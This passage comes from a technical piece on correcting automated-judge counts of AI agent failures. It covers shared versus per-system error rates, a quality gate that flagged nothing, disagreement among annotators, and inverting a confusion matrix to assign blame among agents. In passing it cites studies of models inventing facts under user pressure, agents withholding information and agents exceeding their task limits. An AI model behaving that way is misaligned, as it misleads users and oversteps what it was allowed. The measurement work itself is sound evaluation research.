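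Using one measurement of the judge's error rates to correct the counts for two systems is risky if the judge's errors differ between them. In the earlier example of two systems that both fail in 10% of runs, the judge's false-positive rate was 1% on system A but 10.5% on system B, which had longer traces. If a developer corrects both counts with the error rates measured on A, the corrected failure rate for A is 10%, which is correct, but the rate for B is about 21%, further from the truth than its raw rate of 17.1%.

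Fiedler found the same problem in the biology comparison. Gemma's true score was 4.8 points above Qwen's, but the raw labels put it 12.7 points behind. Correcting both models with shared error rates put Gemma 33 points behind, with an interval that excluded zero. With separate error rates for each model, the Rogan–Gladen estimate put Gemma 0.2 points behind, with an interval from 64 points behind to 53 ahead. The tuned prediction-powered method, with human labels for each model, correctly put Gemma ahead, but its estimate of 15 points was about three times the true gap, and its interval excluded the true value.

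Fiedler recommends checking whether the judge's J (its sensitivity minus its false-positive rate) differs between the systems before using shared error rates to correct their counts. But finding no clear difference doesn't make sharing safe. In mathematics, the interval for the difference in J included zero, yet the shared correction put Gemma 8.9 points behind the other model when the two were practically tied.

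*Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (Crayton, 2026) tested whether pressure from a user makes models invent facts about cities, films and scientists that do not exist. The automatic scorer had an overall F1 of 0.916, but its false-positive rate ranged from 2.6% to 33.3% across prompt types. Prompts that expressed certainty raised the rate of invented claims by 9.3 points when the scorer labelled the responses. The increase was 2.3 points, with an interval that included zero, when the labels came from another language model used as the reference.

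Crayton also tried to correct a different comparison, using 48 labelled responses per prompt type. The corrected difference was 3.2 points, closer to the reference value of 7.0 than the raw 11.3, but its interval ran from −14.6 to 19.7. Labelling the same cases under both prompts and comparing them directly was more useful.

For the 5% mode in the example, 300 human labels per system would give a margin of about ±2.8 points for the difference between two systems. A developer who had reduced the failure rate from 5% to 3% could not be sure of the improvement, even after people had read 600 traces.

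### A judge that flags nothing

No correction can help if the judge's count is zero. *Catching One in Five* describes an agent that takes food and drink orders for a Singapore coffee brand. An automatic quality gate flagged none of 100 conversations, but human readers confirmed 23 distinct defects in them. The Rogan–Gladen estimate is zero or negative when the reported rate is zero, whatever the sensitivity. Prediction-powered inference returns exactly the rate in the human-labelled sample, because a judge that gives every trace the same label adds no information.

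In this case, the zero came mostly from how the developers had connected the system. In a later set of 220 conversations, the judge noted a suspected bug in 125. Of these notes, 114 described a problem with the shopping cart or with confirming an order. The judge could only score intent, brand voice and personalization, and it filed 113 of the 114 under brand voice. The gate ignored all three scores and failed a conversation only when the agent crashed or broke a fixed rule. A developer who gets a count of zero should therefore read the judge's raw output before correcting it.

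A low count from this gate would be little better. The earlier estimate that a reported 10% means a true rate of about 50% assumed no false positives. If the gate wrongly flagged 5% of clean conversations, the true rate would be 33%. The developers had not measured its false-positive rate.

Correcting with MAST's pooled error rates also fails for the withholding-information failure mode. In the 400 open-weight runs, o1 marked this mode in a smaller share of runs than the pooled false-positive rate, so the corrected rate is negative.

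*ScopeBench* (2026), a test of whether agents stay within the limits of their task, relies less on the correction. A program counts the violations it can verify, and the judge labels only the remaining runs. The study's main results are the verified count and the uncorrected total, and it presents the corrected total only as a check on how much the judge's errors could matter.

### Disputed reference labels

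Both corrections treat the human labels as the truth, so when annotators disagree, the corrected rate depends on whose labels the developer uses. *AraCrypto-ML* (2026) corrected a model's labels for Arabic Facebook posts about cryptocurrency. The model put 23.3% of the posts in the "educational" category. The corrected share was 19.5% with the agreed human labels, 12.7% with the first annotator's and 24.0% with the second's, so switching annotators changed the estimate more than correcting it did.

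Labels for agent failures are likely to have the same problem. For *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026), two separate three-person panels labelled the same 182 failed runs using a list of 16 failure modes, and agreement between the panels was only 0.66. The interval around a corrected count doesn't account for this uncertainty.

*Design-Based Supervised Learning with Noisy Human Labels* (Chew and Williams, 2026) offers a partial solution. Two people label a random sample, and an expert reviews some of their labels. The expert's decisions are used to correct the two annotators' labels, which are then used to correct the model's. The developer can send most of the disagreements to the expert, as long as cases where the annotators agreed also have a known chance of review. In the paper's tests, this reduced the error by 10% to 17% compared with using only the expert-reviewed cases. The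 method estimates the rate that this review procedure would find if it covered every trace, which is well defined even if another expert would have decided differently.

Sometimes nobody can determine the right label from the trace. *Measuring Definition Sensitivity in LLM Annotation of Social Science Concepts* (2026) points out that prediction-powered methods assume an expert can assign a text's true label by reading it. This assumption fails when the text lacks the necessary information. Who&When labels often have this problem because they are untested predictions about corrected runs. Correcting a judge with such labels gives a better estimate of what the annotators would have guessed, which may differ from the true labels.

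### Responsible agents and decisive steps

The two-error formula works for yes-or-no questions. For the responsible agent, a judge can make many more kinds of mistake, and how often it wrongly blames one agent depends on which agent was really at fault. Suppose a judge behaves like this on a team of three agents:

| Judge blames | Web browser responsible | Orchestrator responsible | Coder responsible |
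| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Web browser | 80% | 50% | 30% |
| Orchestrator | 15% | 40% | 20% |
| Coder | 5% | 10% | 50% |

This is a confusion matrix. If the web browser causes 50% of the failures, the orchestrator 40% and the coder 10%, the judge wrongly blames the web browser for 46% of the failures that other agents caused. If the orchestrator caused 10% and the coder 40%, that rate would fall to 34% with the same judge. The developer therefore can't correct the count by subtracting a single false-positive rate for the web browser, because the rate depends on how often each of the other agents is at fault.

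Each agent's share of the blame is a sum along its row. For the web browser it is 0.8 × 50% + 0.5 × 40% + 0.3 × 10% = 63%, and the judge blames the orchestrator in 25.5% of failures and the coder in 11.5%. A developer who knows the matrix and the three reported shares can solve the three equations for the true shares. Lee and colleagues give the general form:

true shares = inverse of the confusion matrix × reported shares

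A test of the correction used simulated review scores with six categories, 1,000 items and 200 human labels. The judge put 312 items in a category that actually had 250, and the correction reduced the estimate to 265.

The inversion magnifies random variation. With 300 failed runs and a perfectly known matrix, the orchestrator's corrected share would be 40%, give or take about 21 points. If people had labelled the same runs, the margin would be ±5.5 points. In practice the developer also has to estimate the matrix, which has six unknown rates for three agents and 20 for five. Each agent's column needs enough failures that people have attributed to that agent. In the hand-crafted Who&When logs, the agents other than the web browser account for only 25 failures in total. Lee and colleagues suggest merging rare categories, but that removes detail a developer may want. CaptainAgent assembles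 a different team for each task, so its runs have no common list of agents for a matrix.

Prediction-powered inference corrects the counts without the matrix. For each agent, the developer takes the share of failures in which the judge blames it and subtracts the judge's average error for that agent in the human-labelled sample. The sample still has to be random and large enough to contain failures by the less common agents.

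Step 12 of one run doesn't correspond to step 12 of another, so before either method can work on step labels, the developer has to convert them into categories that mean the same thing in every run, such as whether the decisive step came in the first, middle or last third. The judge's errors probably differ between these categories, since the judge in TraceElephant found late decisive steps far more often than early ones. An uncorrected count would probably make failures appear to start later than they do.
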